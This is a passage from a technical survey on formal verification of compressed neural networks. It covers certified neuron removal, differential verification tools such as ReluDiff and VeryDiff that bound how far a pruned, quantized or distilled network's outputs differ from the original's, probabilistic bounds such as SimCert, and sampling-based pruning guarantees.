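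On sufficiently large MNIST networks, the method removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections, with the same accuracy as networks trained without the penalty. Removing 20% of the neurons from two adjacent layers removes 36% of the weights between them. On CIFAR-10, the method removed up to 56% of the connections. The largest networks had two layers of 800 neurons or five layers of 100, and many of the largest MNIST runs reached the three-hour limit.

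Ordinary pruning would not select the same connections. Serra and colleagues checked when magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights first, would remove the connections into or out of inactive neurons. Some remained until it had removed 99% of all connections, even though deleting them would have changed nothing.

They also tried skipping the solver and treating a neuron as stable if it never changed state on the training images. This marked 32% of neurons in the MNIST networks and 41% in the CIFAR-10 networks, and only about 1% of those changed state on test images. Some newer compression methods also rely on how neurons behave on sampled data. *Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025) folds neurons that are active on most of a dataset, "even if not guaranteed by the weight structure". *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues,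 2026) uses sampled inputs to choose neurons, then adjusts their biases to make them stable. Without a separate bound on the error, a network compressed in these ways is lossily compressed, even if the neurons rarely change state.

### Certified removal around particular inputs

A robustness query covers a much smaller set than all valid images, so far more neurons are stable on it. On queries about 12 image classifiers, Zhong and colleagues' exact method made networks 10.6 times smaller on average and 95 times smaller at best. Each reduction took 0.14 to 3.5 seconds on average, depending on the network. Deciding exactly whether a neuron is stable is NP-hard, but they used CROWN's bounds, which are sound and quick to compute. If these bounds are too loose to prove a neuron stable, the neuron stays in the network.

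The gain in verification time was smaller. α,β-CROWN ran about 1.5 times as fast on the reduced networks and proved 11 more properties. Verifiers already avoid splitting cases on stable neurons, so removing these neurons saves arithmetic but doesn't shorten the search much. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) and *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) both include this kind of removal as a routine part of verification.

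*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses verified removal to find circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. The method starts with the whole network and tries setting one neuron or convolutional filter at a time to zero. The verifier α,β-CROWN analyses the original and reduced networks side by side, and the removal is kept only if it proves that their outputs stay within a tolerance δ of each other for every input near the chosen images. Each check covers all removals so far, so δ bounds their combined effect.

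Hadad and colleagues compared this proof-based procedure with a version that uses sampled inputs instead, building 100 circuits per dataset with each. All the circuits built with proofs stayed within tolerance throughout the input set.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that stayed within tolerance | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 2,971 s |
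| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 180 s |

Sampling took less than a second per circuit, but most of the circuits it produced exceeded the tolerance somewhere in the input set. Keeping one to three more components on average was enough to obtain a proof.

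Removing one component at a time doesn't always find the smallest network. If two neurons always cancel each other, the procedure keeps both, because deleting only one changes the output even though deleting both would not. One pass takes one query per component, and if passes are repeated until no single removal is possible, the total number of queries can grow with the square of the number of components.

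### When verified removal is worth the cost

Verified removal is a poor substitute for ordinary pruning if the aim is a much smaller network. Over the whole input domain, it removed about 4% of neurons from ACAS Xu and 20% from suitably trained MNIST classifiers, while ordinary pruning removed 89% of ResNet-56's weights. The much larger exact reductions apply only to small input sets. A product using such a network would have to reject inputs outside the set or send them to the original network.

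This kind of removal is more useful as a last step. A team can prune, fine-tune and verify a network, then delete the neurons that are always inactive on the whole input domain. The proof still holds because deleting them doesn't change the function. Folding active neurons can change the rounding, so it has to come before the final verification.

Whether this kind of removal is worth trying depends largely on how the network was trained. Without an ℓ₁ penalty, Serra and colleagues found almost nothing to remove, so a team that receives a finished network may use hours of solver time for little gain. The team can check beforehand, with little compute, by running a few thousand inputs through the network and counting the neurons that never change state. That count is an upper limit on the number of stable neurons.

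## Bounding the worst-case difference between two networks

Verified removal usually removes little from a network because it must leave the outputs unchanged. Ordinary pruning, quantization and fine-tuning change the outputs, but a proof about the resulting network g can still carry over to the original network f if we also bound their worst-case difference by proving that f and g are ε-equivalent on P for a small enough ε.

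### The margin rule

Suppose |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in P, and a verifier proves that g never exceeds c − ε on P. Then, for any x in P,

f(x) ≤ g(x) + ε ≤ (c − ε) + ε = c,

so f never exceeds c. In the three-neuron example, ε is 1 and the pruned network never exceeds 2, so f never exceeds 3.

A classifier needs twice the margin, as in the transfer theorem for pruned classifiers described earlier. If no score differs by more than ε, and g scores class k more than 2ε above every other class j, then

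f_k(x) ≥ g_k(x) − ε > g_j(x) + ε ≥ f_j(x),

so f also chooses class k. If g gives two classes 3.0 and 1.5 and ε is 0.5, f gives them at least 2.5 and at most 2.0, and the order is safe. With ε = 0.8, the scores could become 2.2 and 2.3.

More generally, a property of the form a₁y₁ + … + a_m y_m ≤ c about the outputs y needs a margin of ε(|a₁| + … + |a_m|). A limit on a single output needs ε, and a comparison of two outputs needs 2ε.

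The factor of 2 makes the bound looser than necessary if compression mostly raises or lowers all the scores together. A team can then bound the change in the gap between two scores by adding a final layer to both networks that subtracts one score from the other.

Tracking the sign of f − g also helps. In the three-neuron example, f − g lies in [0, 1], so a lower bound proved for g holds unchanged for f, and only upper bounds need a margin of 1.

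The condition |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε is symmetric, so the rule also works from f to g. A team that has verified f with enough margin can compress it without redoing the proofs, as long as it proves the bound for the network it deploys.

### Why two separate analyses are not enough

The obvious way to bound the difference is to bound each network's output and subtract. In the three-neuron example, interval bounds put f in [−0.5, 3] and g in [−0.5, 2]. The difference then lies in

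[−0.5 − 2, 3 + 0.5] = [−2.5, 3.5].

The lower end would require f to output −0.5 on an input where g outputs 2, but f is never below g. An ε of 3.5 proves only that f never exceeds 5.5, which is looser than the limit of 3 that the interval bounds on f already gave.

Tighter bounds on each network don't solve this problem. The exact output range of g is [0, 2], and subtracting that range from itself gives [−2, 2], even though the true difference is always 0. This happens because the ranges don't keep track of which outputs come from the same input. A joint analysis cancels h₁ and h₂ before computing any ranges, which leaves 5h₃ and the correct interval [0, 1].

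### Tracking the difference layer by layer

In a deep network, the shared parts don't cancel in one line of algebra. Differential verification, which Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced in 2020 with a tool named ReluDiff, cancels them one layer at a time. Let u and v be the outputs of some layer in f and g, and let d = u − v. If the next layer computes W₁u + b₁ in f and W₂v + b₂ in g, the new difference is

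W₁d + (W₁ − W₂)v + (b₁ − b₂).

This follows from adding and subtracting W₁v. The weights of f multiply the difference from the previous layer, and the change in the weights adds a new difference proportional to the outputs of g. If compression did not change the layer, the second and third terms are zero.

The difference then has to pass through the ReLUs. For one neuron, let u and v now stand for its weighted sums in f and g, with d = u − v. Each sum can be always on, always off or unstable over P, which gives nine cases:

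| Neuron in f | Neuron in g | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 |
| On | Off | u |
| Off | On | −v |
| On | On | d |
| Unstable | Off | max(0, u) |
| Off | Unstable | −max(0, v) |
| Unstable | On | d + max(0, −u) |
| On | Unstable | d − max(0, −v) |
| Unstable | Unstable | Between 0 and d |

The last case accounts for most of the benefit. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or widens the gap between them, so the new difference lies between 0 and the old one. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum ranges over [−5, 5] in both networks but the two sums never differ by more than 0.3, the outputs after the ReLU also differ by at most 0.3. Analyzing the networks separately would put both outputs in [0, 5] and allow a difference of up to 5.

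The three-neuron example shows the whole procedure if fine-tuning first changes some weights. Let the pruned and fine-tuned network be

g = 1.1 max(0, x₁ + 0.9x₂) − 0.5h₂.

1. Both networks receive the same input, so the difference starts at 0.
2. In the first neuron, the weight of x₂ has changed by 0.1. The difference is 0.1x₂, which lies in [0, 0.1]. The neuron is on in both networks, so the ReLU leaves the difference unchanged.
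3. The second neuron has the same weights in both networks. Its difference is 0 and stays 0, even though the neuron is unstable.
4. The third neuron no longer exists in g. The analysis adds a placeholder to g whose weights are all zero, so the difference is h₃ itself, in [0, 0.2].
5. At the output, the old differences contribute 1 × [0, 0.1] + 5 × [0, 0.2] = [0, 1.1]. The first neuron's outgoing weight has changed from 1 to 1.1, and this neuron outputs at most 1.9 in g, so the change contributes [−0.19, 0].

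The total is [−0.19, 1.1], compared with [−2.59, 3.5] from analyzing the networks separately. The true range is [−0.1, 0.91]. Some of the remaining looseness comes from replacing formulas with intervals too early. The first neuron's contributions add up to 0.1x₂ − 0.1(x₁ + 0.9x₂) = 0.01x₂ − 0.1x₁, and keeping that formula until the end gives a total of [−0.1, 1.01].

### From ReluDiff to VeryDiff

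ReluDiff keeps such formulas by storing a lower and an upper bound on each difference as linear functions of the inputs. Its successor, NeuroDiff, tightened the approximations at unstable neurons. VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, replaced the linear bounds with zonotopes. A zonotope describes every neuron in a layer as a weighted sum of the same parameters, each varying between −1 and 1. VeryDiff computes one zonotope for f, one for g and one for their difference, and all three share parameters. Without the shared parameters, the difference zonotope would be no tighter than the result of subtracting the other two.

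If the bound on the difference is too loose, VeryDiff cuts P in half along one input and analyses each half. It picks the input it estimates to have the most influence on the bounds, either directly or by making neurons unstable. The method is not guaranteed to be complete because it never splits on individual neurons.

Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on pruned networks from earlier studies. The 306 ACAS Xu queries involve networks with 5% to 30% of their neurons removed, with ε = 0.05. The 701 MNIST queries involve a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, pruned by 5%, with ε = 1. The table also includes NNEquiv, an earlier equivalence tool that does not use the similarity between weights.

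| Tool | ACAS Xu, proved | ACAS Xu, counterexamples | MNIST, proved | MNIST, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

Half of the ACAS Xu queries have counterexamples, so even moderate pruning often moved an output by more than 0.05 somewhere in the input set. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples than VeryDiff, probably because it begins with adversarial attacks. A team could run an attack first and use VeryDiff only if the attack finds no counterexample.

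The comparison puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage. Every tool ran on a single CPU thread with a two-minute limit, but α,β-CROWN is designed for GPUs. It also received the two networks as one combined network, as a general verifier must.

Teuber and colleagues also ran VeryDiff without the difference zonotope, so that it analysed each network separately and subtracted the results. On ACAS Xu, this version still proved 149 queries, so VeryDiff's lead there must have another cause, presumably its input splitting, which works well with only five inputs. On MNIST, it proved only 23 queries, compared with 352 for the full version. Splitting 784 pixels finely enough to make up for loose bounds is infeasible, so tracking the difference is decisive for images.

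Retraining after pruning makes the task harder. Another 3,200 queries used MNIST networks that had lost 21% or 51% of their weights and then been trained further, which changed the remaining weights too. VeryDiff proved 484 of these queries, compared with 106 without the difference zonotope, and found 310 counterexamples. It left about three quarters undecided.

When VeryDiff appeared, no equivalence tool had a principled argument for soundness under floating-point rounding. An ε proved with one of these tools therefore applies to exact arithmetic, and a cautious team would add an allowance for rounding in both networks.

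### Why agreement on the class gains nothing

For a classifier, Top-1 equivalence may seem more natural, because a proof about the chosen class carries over from one network to the other without requiring the top score to lead by any margin. Neither kind of equivalence implies the other. Multiplying every score by ten changes no classification but can change the scores greatly. A change of 0.1 in each score can reverse a choice between classes scored 1.0 and 0.9.

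VeryDiff tests Top-1 equivalence with linear programs. For each pair of classes k and j, it assumes that f scores k highest and computes the most by which g could score j above k. If this maximum is never positive, the networks always agree. With ten classes, this takes 90 optimizations for each piece of the input set.

Tracking the difference made VeryDiff slower on Top-1 queries, and it proved slightly fewer of them. On the pruned MNIST networks, it proved 885 with the difference zonotope and 895 without it. On the retrained networks, it proved 1,401 with the zonotope and 1,433 without it.

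Teuber and colleagues argue that this is a limit of differential verification in general. Suppose f scores k above j by at least t, and no score differs between the networks by more than ε. Then g scores k above j by at least t − 2ε. Top-1 equivalence has to cover inputs where f scores k barely above j, so t = 0 and the guaranteed gap is −2ε. This is negative for any ε > 0, so the bound cannot rule out that g's top class differs from f's. The bound is useful only if f scores k above j by more than 2ε.

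### Requiring the original to be confident

Classifiers usually report a confidence, which they compute from the scores z with the softmax function:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

Teuber and colleagues use this to define a weaker property, δ-Top-1 equivalence. It requires g to choose the same class as f on every input where f's confidence is at least δ.

A confidence threshold implies a gap between scores. If p_k is at least δ, the other classes share at most 1 − δ, so p_k / p_j is at least δ/(1 − δ) for every other class j. This ratio equals e^(z_k − z_j), and therefore

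z_k − z_j ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

The gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, at δ = 0.9 and about 4.6 at δ = 0.99. At δ = 0.5 the gap is 0, and the problem with Top-1 equivalence returns.

If no score differs by more than 1 between the two networks, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2, which is less than 2.2. A proof of ε-equivalence with ε = 1, as in the MNIST queries above, therefore also proves 0.9-Top-1 equivalence.

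The property also helps transfer a proof from g to f. Suppose a verifier proves that g chooses class k throughout P. Then on any input in P, f either chooses k or has confidence below δ. That may be enough if the product passes low-confidence cases to a person. The guarantee is less useful if f tends to be overconfident, and it may apply to few inputs if δ is very high.

The tests used small networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Each had 40 to 160 hidden neurons. Pruning removed 10% to 50% of them, and the networks then trained for up to one more pass through the data. VeryDiff found counterexamples to 1,427 of 1,600 queries, which is not surprising, since pruning had cut the accuracy of several networks from about 75% to below 50%. Of the remaining 173 queries, VeryDiff proved 77 and α,β-CROWN proved 18.

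VeryDiff proved 73 queries without tracking differences, so most of that lead has another source. The difference zonotope mattered more at the thresholds a user would want. For one network with 10% of its neurons removed, VeryDiff proved 0.9-Top-1 equivalence in five minutes. Without the difference zonotope, VeryDiff had covered only 19% of the input set after ten minutes.

The softmax condition is exact for two classes and loose for more. With five classes, a gap of 2.2 over every other class can give a confidence of only 0.69. VeryDiff therefore checks more inputs than the property requires, which is sound but can produce spurious counterexamples.

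### Quantized networks

Quantization keeps every neuron, so the neurons of the two networks match one to one, but rounding adds a new error in each layer. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) presents a tool for networks whose weights and activations are both quantized. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff can handle rounded weights, which are just different weights, but not rounded activations.

Zhang and colleagues change the layer-by-layer method in two ways. They widen the difference interval by half a rounding step at each end for every hidden neuron. They also account for the cap on a quantized neuron's output, which cannot exceed the largest value that the chosen number of bits can represent. This cap gives a quantized neuron six possible states instead of three, so the nine ReLU cases become 18.

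The small example has two hidden neurons, with quantized weights and activations rounded to the nearest quarter. Over a set of nine inputs, its largest difference from the original network is 0.067. With only the weights quantized, the largest difference would be 0.044, so a proof that ignored the rounding of activations would understate the error by about a third.

If the difference interval is too wide, QEBVerif translates both networks into one mixed-integer linear program and searches for an input whose error reaches the limit. The program includes the difference intervals already computed for the hidden neurons, which helps on hard queries. This stage makes the tool complete as well as sound. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu and MNIST networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, quantized to between 4 and 10 bits.

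For classifiers, QEBVerif bounds only the score of the class that f predicts for the unperturbed input. The margin rule also requires bounds on the other classes' scores, so this result alone does not show that the two networks predict the same class.

### Semidefinite bounds

Li, Drummond and Duncan (2020), in *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks*, bound the difference in a single optimization over all layers. Their method replaces each activation function with quadratic constraints that the function always satisfies. For example, a ReLU with input z and output y satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The constraints can also link neurons in different networks. If the inputs to two ReLUs differ by d, their outputs differ by some r between 0 and d, which is equivalent to r(d − r) ≥ 0.

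A semidefinite program then looks for the smallest constants for which these inequalities imply

‖f(x) − g(x′)‖² ≤ γ + γ₁‖x‖² + γ₂‖x′‖² + γ₃‖x − x′‖².

The two inputs can differ, for example when x′ is a rounded version of x. For a pruned network the inputs are the same, so the last term disappears. The bound can grow with the size of the input, so getting a single ε requires evaluating the bound at the largest input in P.

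The method also covers smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which have no distinct on and off states, but it scales poorly. For related programs that certify robustness, Li and colleagues cite running time that grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons and memory use that grows with the fourth. At those rates, doubling the number of neurons would multiply the time by 64 and the memory by 16. This makes the method impractical for most networks that are too large for an ordinary verifier, which are the ones people want to reduce.

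### Newer tools and larger networks

Recent work on differential verification mostly checks global robustness, which compares two inputs to one network. Whenever two inputs anywhere in a large region are close, their outputs must be close or their classes must match. The same layer rule applies, but the weights are identical, so the term (W₁ − W₂)v vanishes and any difference comes from the inputs.

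In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this on VeryDiff's code and checked the core of the soundness proof with the proof assistant Isabelle. It handles networks with up to 500 ReLU neurons and 561 inputs, compared with 15 ReLU neurons for the previous best method. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the problem into cases by the sign of d, the difference between paired neurons. The difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and d, and knowing the sign of d turns this into two linear bounds. Their tool solved more problems, and solved them faster, than versions that split on individual neurons.

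Both ideas could in principle help compare f with a compressed g, but neither study tests this. No newer tool dedicated to bounding the worst-case difference between two networks seems to have appeared by December 2026. General verifiers can bound this difference for some pairs, as Hadad and colleagues' work on circuits shows.

The largest network in the VeryDiff experiments has three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. The 89-hour run described earlier used a much larger teacher, with 4.2 million parameters. These methods are still far from handling language models. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) addresses large models, but it compares implementations of the same model, not a model with its compressed copy. *SimCert* (2026) offers probabilistic certificates for compressed networks instead of worst-case bounds.

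### Merging two networks of different depth

VeryDiff requires both networks to have the same number of layers, which excludes many student networks. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) avoids this requirement by merging the two networks into one that computes f − g. Both networks run side by side on the same input. Extra layers pass the smaller network's values along unchanged until the larger one has finished, and a final layer subtracts the outputs. An ordinary verifier then bounds the output of the merged network. "Approximate bisimulation" is a control theory term for two systems whose outputs stay within a fixed distance of each other.

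In Xiang and Shao's first example, f is a random network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons. They trained a student with two layers of 10 neurons on its outputs and proved a bound of 26.12 on the worst-case difference. Whether this is small depends on how much f's outputs vary, which they show only in a plot. A student that always outputs the midpoint of f's range is never wrong by more than half of that range, so the bound of 26.12 improves on a constant only if f's outputs span more than 52.24.

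In their second example, they compressed 27 ACAS Xu networks to two hidden layers of 10 neurons each, computed ε for each pair, and checked one safety property on the small networks with the unsafe region enlarged by ε. The property held with that margin on 18 of the small networks, which proves it for the corresponding originals. The other nine results were inconclusive. Three of those originals violate the property, so no sound method could have proved it. The other six satisfy it, but ε was too large for the check to prove it.

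Among the 24 networks that satisfy the property, the proof carried over whenever ε was 0.0254 or less and failed in all other cases, where ε was 0.0369 or more.

Checking the small networks first saves about 19% of the total verification time. Checking all 27 took 13 seconds, while verifying all the originals took 2,238 seconds. But nine of the checks were inconclusive, so those originals still need to be verified. They include the five slowest and account for 1,792 of the 2,238 seconds. The 19% excludes the time needed to compute ε, which Xiang and Shao don't report. Each merged network contains the whole original plus the student, so computing ε may well have taken longer than verifying the original.

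### Is bounding the difference any easier than verifying the original?

One objection to the whole approach is that both tasks are coNP-complete, so a team might as well verify f and forget about g.

In the worst case the objection is correct. If g always outputs 0, ε-equivalence means |f(x)| ≤ ε on P, which is an ordinary verification query about f. A method that was fast for every pair of networks would therefore also be fast for every query of this kind. The merged network is even harder for a general verifier than f alone. If f has m unstable neurons and g has n, the verifier may have to check up to 2^(m+n) combinations instead of 2^m.

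The worst-case result covers arbitrary pairs of networks, including pairs where one network is the constant 0, which nobody uses as a compressed network. But a lightly pruned or quantized network has nearly the same weights as its original, so the bound on the difference can stay small through many unstable neurons without any case splits. VeryDiff's results on pruned MNIST networks show that this happens in practice.

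The speed advantage of tracking differences depends on how much the network has changed. Teuber and colleagues tested small networks that classify rice grains and added up the absolute differences in weights between the original and changed networks. When the total was below 20, tracking differences was often more than 100 times as fast as analyzing each network separately. The advantage shrank as pruning and retraining increased the total. It was also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two, partly because approximation errors build up from layer to layer.

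Bounding the difference can also pay off if the bound serves many properties. Suppose it takes time D to compute, and verifying one property takes T_f on the original and T_g on the reduced network. For n properties, the indirect route is faster if

D + nT_g < nT_f, or n > D/(T_f − T_g).

If computing the bound takes as long as ten verifications of f, and verifying g takes 1% as long as verifying f, the team saves time overall once it has at least eleven properties to check. The properties must all concern inputs in the set where the bound holds, and each must hold on g with enough margin to cover the bound. This method suits a controller with a list of requirements over one operating range. It suits image robustness less well, because each image has its own input set and usually only one property to check.

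Proving equivalence is also useful when no formal property exists. A team may have validated f through months of simulation and field trials that nobody can restate as a condition on outputs. Without a specification, the team can't verify the compressed network g on its own, but it can prove that g's outputs never differ from f's by more than ε. The trial results then apply to g up to that difference, at least for individual outputs. In a closed loop, small differences can accumulate because each output changes the next input.

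### Why distilled students gain least

Differential verification assumes that the neurons it pairs compute similar things. This assumption can fail even when the two networks have identical outputs. For example, if one is the pruned network h₁ − 0.5h₂ and the other is the same network with its two neurons listed in the opposite order, the method compares h₁ with h₂.

With both inputs in [0, 1], h₁ − h₂ lies in [0, 2]. The old differences contribute 1 × [0, 2] − 0.5 × [−2, 0] = [0, 3] to the output. The outgoing weights also appear to have changed by 1.5 in opposite directions, which contributes 1.5h₂ − 1.5h₁, or [−3, 1.5] in interval arithmetic. The total is [−3, 4.5]. Bounding the two networks separately would have given [−2.5, 2.5], so pairing the wrong neurons gives a looser bound than not pairing them.

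Putting the neurons back in order solves the problem here. This generally doesn't work for a student trained from scratch, because its neurons have no guaranteed counterparts in the teacher. Little then cancels in the term (W₁ − W₂)v, so it is about as large as the layer's own outputs.

The remaining option is to analyze the merged network, which contains the whole teacher as well as the student. This can still be worthwhile if one bound can be used for many properties, or if the teacher is the only available specification. For proving a single property of the teacher, running the verifier on the teacher itself is usually better.

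## Bounds that hold for most inputs

A bound on the worst-case difference covers every input, so a few unusual inputs can make it too large to use. A weaker guarantee allows exceptions:

for x drawn from a distribution D, |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε with probability at least γ.

In the three-neuron example, the pruned network g differs from the original f by up to 1.0, but by more than 0.5 only where x₁ + x₂ is above 1.9. That region is a triangle with an area of 0.005, so on uniformly drawn inputs the networks differ by at most 0.5 with probability 99.5%. The margin rule still applies, but its conclusion is guaranteed only outside the triangle. Since g never exceeds 2, f stays within its limit of 2.5 with probability at least 99.5%, even though it violates the property at (1, 1).

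### Region, distribution and confidence

The 99.5% figure depends on how the inputs are distributed. If both inputs are uniform between 0.9 and 1, the same two networks differ by more than 0.5 on half of the inputs, and f exceeds its limit on a third. A guarantee of this kind therefore has to specify the input region and the distribution over it.

A bound that holds for most inputs also needs a statement of how certain its probability is. The 99.5% is exact because it comes from geometry. An estimate made by running both networks on random inputs needs a second probability, because the sample might be lucky. If n independent samples show no difference above ε, then, with 95% confidence, exceptions make up less than about 3/n of the distribution. About 30,000 such samples therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the networks stay within ε on 99.99% of inputs. Papers use the word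 "confidence" for both the 99.99%, which describes the inputs, and the 95%, which describes the sampling.

Plain sampling works for any two networks that take the same inputs, even a teacher and a student with entirely different internal structures, so a more elaborate method should offer something that sampling doesn't.

### SimCert: probabilities from linear bounds

*SimCert*, from March 2026, presents a method for calculating the probability. Like worst-case tools, it propagates bounds on the difference through both networks together. This gives two linear functions of the input, one never above f − g in the region and one never below it. If the inputs vary independently and uniformly, the mean and variance of each linear function are easy to compute. A standard inequality then limits how often each function is far from its mean.

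Write such a function as c₁X₁ + … + c_nX_n + d, where each input X_i has a range of width w. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the function exceeds its mean by t or more to

exp(−2t² / (w²(c₁² + … + c_n²))).

Bernstein's inequality gives the limit

exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)),

where σ² is the function's variance and M its largest deviation from the mean. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the ranges of the inputs. Bernstein's also uses the variance, so it can give a smaller limit when most values lie close to the mean.

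The paper's example has one input X, uniform on [−1, 1]. The lower function is 0.09x − 0.45, the upper function is 0.03x + 0.40, and ε is 0.5. The difference can leave the allowed range only if the upper function exceeds 0.5 or the lower function falls below −0.5. The upper function has a mean of 0.40 and a t of 0.1, and the lower function has a mean of −0.45 and a t of 0.05.

| | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Exact |
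|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the upper function exceeds 0.5, at most | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0 |
| Probability that the lower function is below −0.5, at most | 0.857 | 0.743 | 0.222 |
| Guaranteed probability of a difference within 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.236 | 0.778 |

The values in the exact column are simple to calculate. The upper function never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one is below −0.5 only when x < −5/9, which happens with probability 2/9. Both inequalities therefore lose most of the guarantee that the linear functions already provide, and Bernstein's is the worse one for the upper function. The two linear functions also give a worst-case bound of 0.54.

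The exact distribution of a linear function is harder to compute when there are many inputs, but a computer can approximate it closely by adding the inputs' contributions one at a time. Using this approximation might improve the result more than switching from one inequality to the other.

### Certified radii on CIFAR-10

*SimCert* also reports how far the inputs can move before the guarantee fails. The test used a CIFAR-10 classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons and pruned versions of it. Only 30 randomly chosen pixels varied, within a radius r of their original values. In the last two columns, the networks must agree within ε on 99.99% of the region by volume.

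| Pruned | ε | Worst-case radius | Radius, Hoeffding | Radius, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

At 10% pruning, allowing exceptions on 0.01% of the region increases the radius by 17%. The rows don't show how pruning affects similarity, because the tolerance ε changes too. The 15%-pruned network has larger radii than the 10%-pruned one, presumably because its tolerance is looser.

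Bernstein's inequality as printed in the paper can't explain the last column by itself. The paper defines M as the largest deviation of the whole linear function. If that function can exceed ε anywhere in the region, M is at least t. The exponent's magnitude is then at most t²/(2Mt/3) ≤ 1.5, so the upper bound on the probability of an exception is at least e^(−1.5), or about 22%. This formula could give a 99.99% guarantee only if the linear functions already ruled out every exception. The experiments may have used the usual version for sums, in which M is the largest deviation of a single term. The worst-case radii also come from another tool, NeuroDiff, so part of the gap may reflect different linear bounds.

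The comparison doesn't include plain sampling, which could support a 99.99% claim at a given radius with about 30,000 runs of each network. But the calculation carries no risk of an unlucky sample, and it can in principle reach probabilities such as 1 − 10⁻¹², for which sampling would need trillions of runs.

The new part of *SimCert* is the probability calculation. Existing differential verifiers could already handle pruning, although the paper also claims that they can't, because deleted neurons leave layers of different widths. *SimCert* puts a zero in place of each deleted neuron. Teuber and colleagues had already described padding the narrower layer with zero rows, and they tested VeryDiff on pruned networks. Wang and Wang (2024) built VeriPrune for node-pruned networks. It completes the smaller network with "virtual" nodes, and it verified 1,067 of 1,272 properties on 49 networks. Even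 the worst-case radii in the table are NeuroDiff results for pruned networks.

### Pruning by random sampling

Some pruning methods come with a probabilistic bound on the error they introduce. Baykal, Liebenwein and colleagues (2019), in *SiPPing Neural Networks*, estimate how much each weight matters from a small batch of inputs. In the simplest case, all weights and incoming values are nonnegative. The sensitivity of weight w_j is then the largest share it contributes to its neuron's weighted sum on any input in the batch:

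s_j = max over sampled x of w_j a_j(x) / Σ_k w_k a_k(x),

where a_j(x) is the value that the weight multiplies. (For mixed signs, the method treats positive and negative parts separately.)

One version of the method, SiPPDet, keeps the weights with the highest sensitivities. Its relative error in the weighted sum is at most a constant times the total sensitivity of the deleted weights. Another version, SiPPRand, draws weights at random, with probabilities q_j proportional to their sensitivities, and deletes those it never draws. If it draws a weight n_j times in N draws, it multiplies that weight by n_j/(Nq_j). For example, a weight with a 5% chance per draw that comes up once in ten draws doubles. This rescaling keeps the expected weighted sum equal to the original. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

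Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2019), in *Provable Filter Pruning for Efficient Neural Networks*, apply the same idea to whole convolutional filters. Deleting filters makes a network smaller without special software for sparse weights. Both papers combine the errors of all layers into a guarantee for the output. For SiPP it has the form

‖g(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε‖f(x)‖ with probability at least 1 − δ.

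The probability covers both the random choices made during pruning and a new input drawn from the data distribution. The bound isn't guaranteed for every input because the sensitivities are computed from a sample, and a weight that matters only on rare inputs may appear unimportant in that sample. Liebenwein and colleagues define sensitivity this way because taking the maximum over all possible inputs would protect rare cases but make the method keep more filters.

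In the three-neuron example, h₁ and h₃ both increase the output. At (1, 1), h₃ supplies a third of their combined contribution. But a batch of 50 uniformly drawn inputs has a 36% chance of having no points in the triangle where h₃ is active. The sensitivity of h₃ would then be zero, and the method would delete it.

The bounds can also be too loose to guide pruning. In the filter method, the number of draws for a layer is

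(6 + 2ε) S K ln(4η/δ) / ε²,

where S is the sum of the sensitivities, K is a constant and η is the number of filters in the widest layer. S is at least 1, because the shares add up to 1 on any single input. Take S = K = 1, η = 512 and δ = 0.01. A relative error of 10% in one layer then requires about 7,600 draws from at most 512 filters, which would delete almost nothing unless a few filters dominated. With 256 draws, which guarantee that at least half of 512 filters go, the formula permits an error of 59%. In practice, users usually fix the network's size and let the algorithm find the ε that fits.

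Both papers then retrain the pruned network, and the theorem doesn't cover the new weights. After retraining, SiPP performed about as well as ordinary magnitude pruning. The theory is therefore more useful as evidence that the pruning criterion is sensible than as a guarantee about the deployed network.

*Generalization Bounds for MBP via Sparse Matrix Sketching* (Guha, Dubey and Huo, 2023) analyses a randomized form of magnitude pruning and assumes that trained weights follow a normal distribution. Its error bound applies to any given input, with a probability that comes from the weights and the pruning rather than from the inputs. For three layers and a 99% probability, the error allowance in each layer has to be 300 times a base value. Someone who has both the original and pruned networks could measure the change in each weight matrix directly, without needing the assumption or the probability.

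### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a sample of past errors into a limit on the next error, without assuming a particular error distribution. Suppose k errors and one new error are independent draws from the same distribution. To obtain a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − α, sort the k known errors and take the one in position

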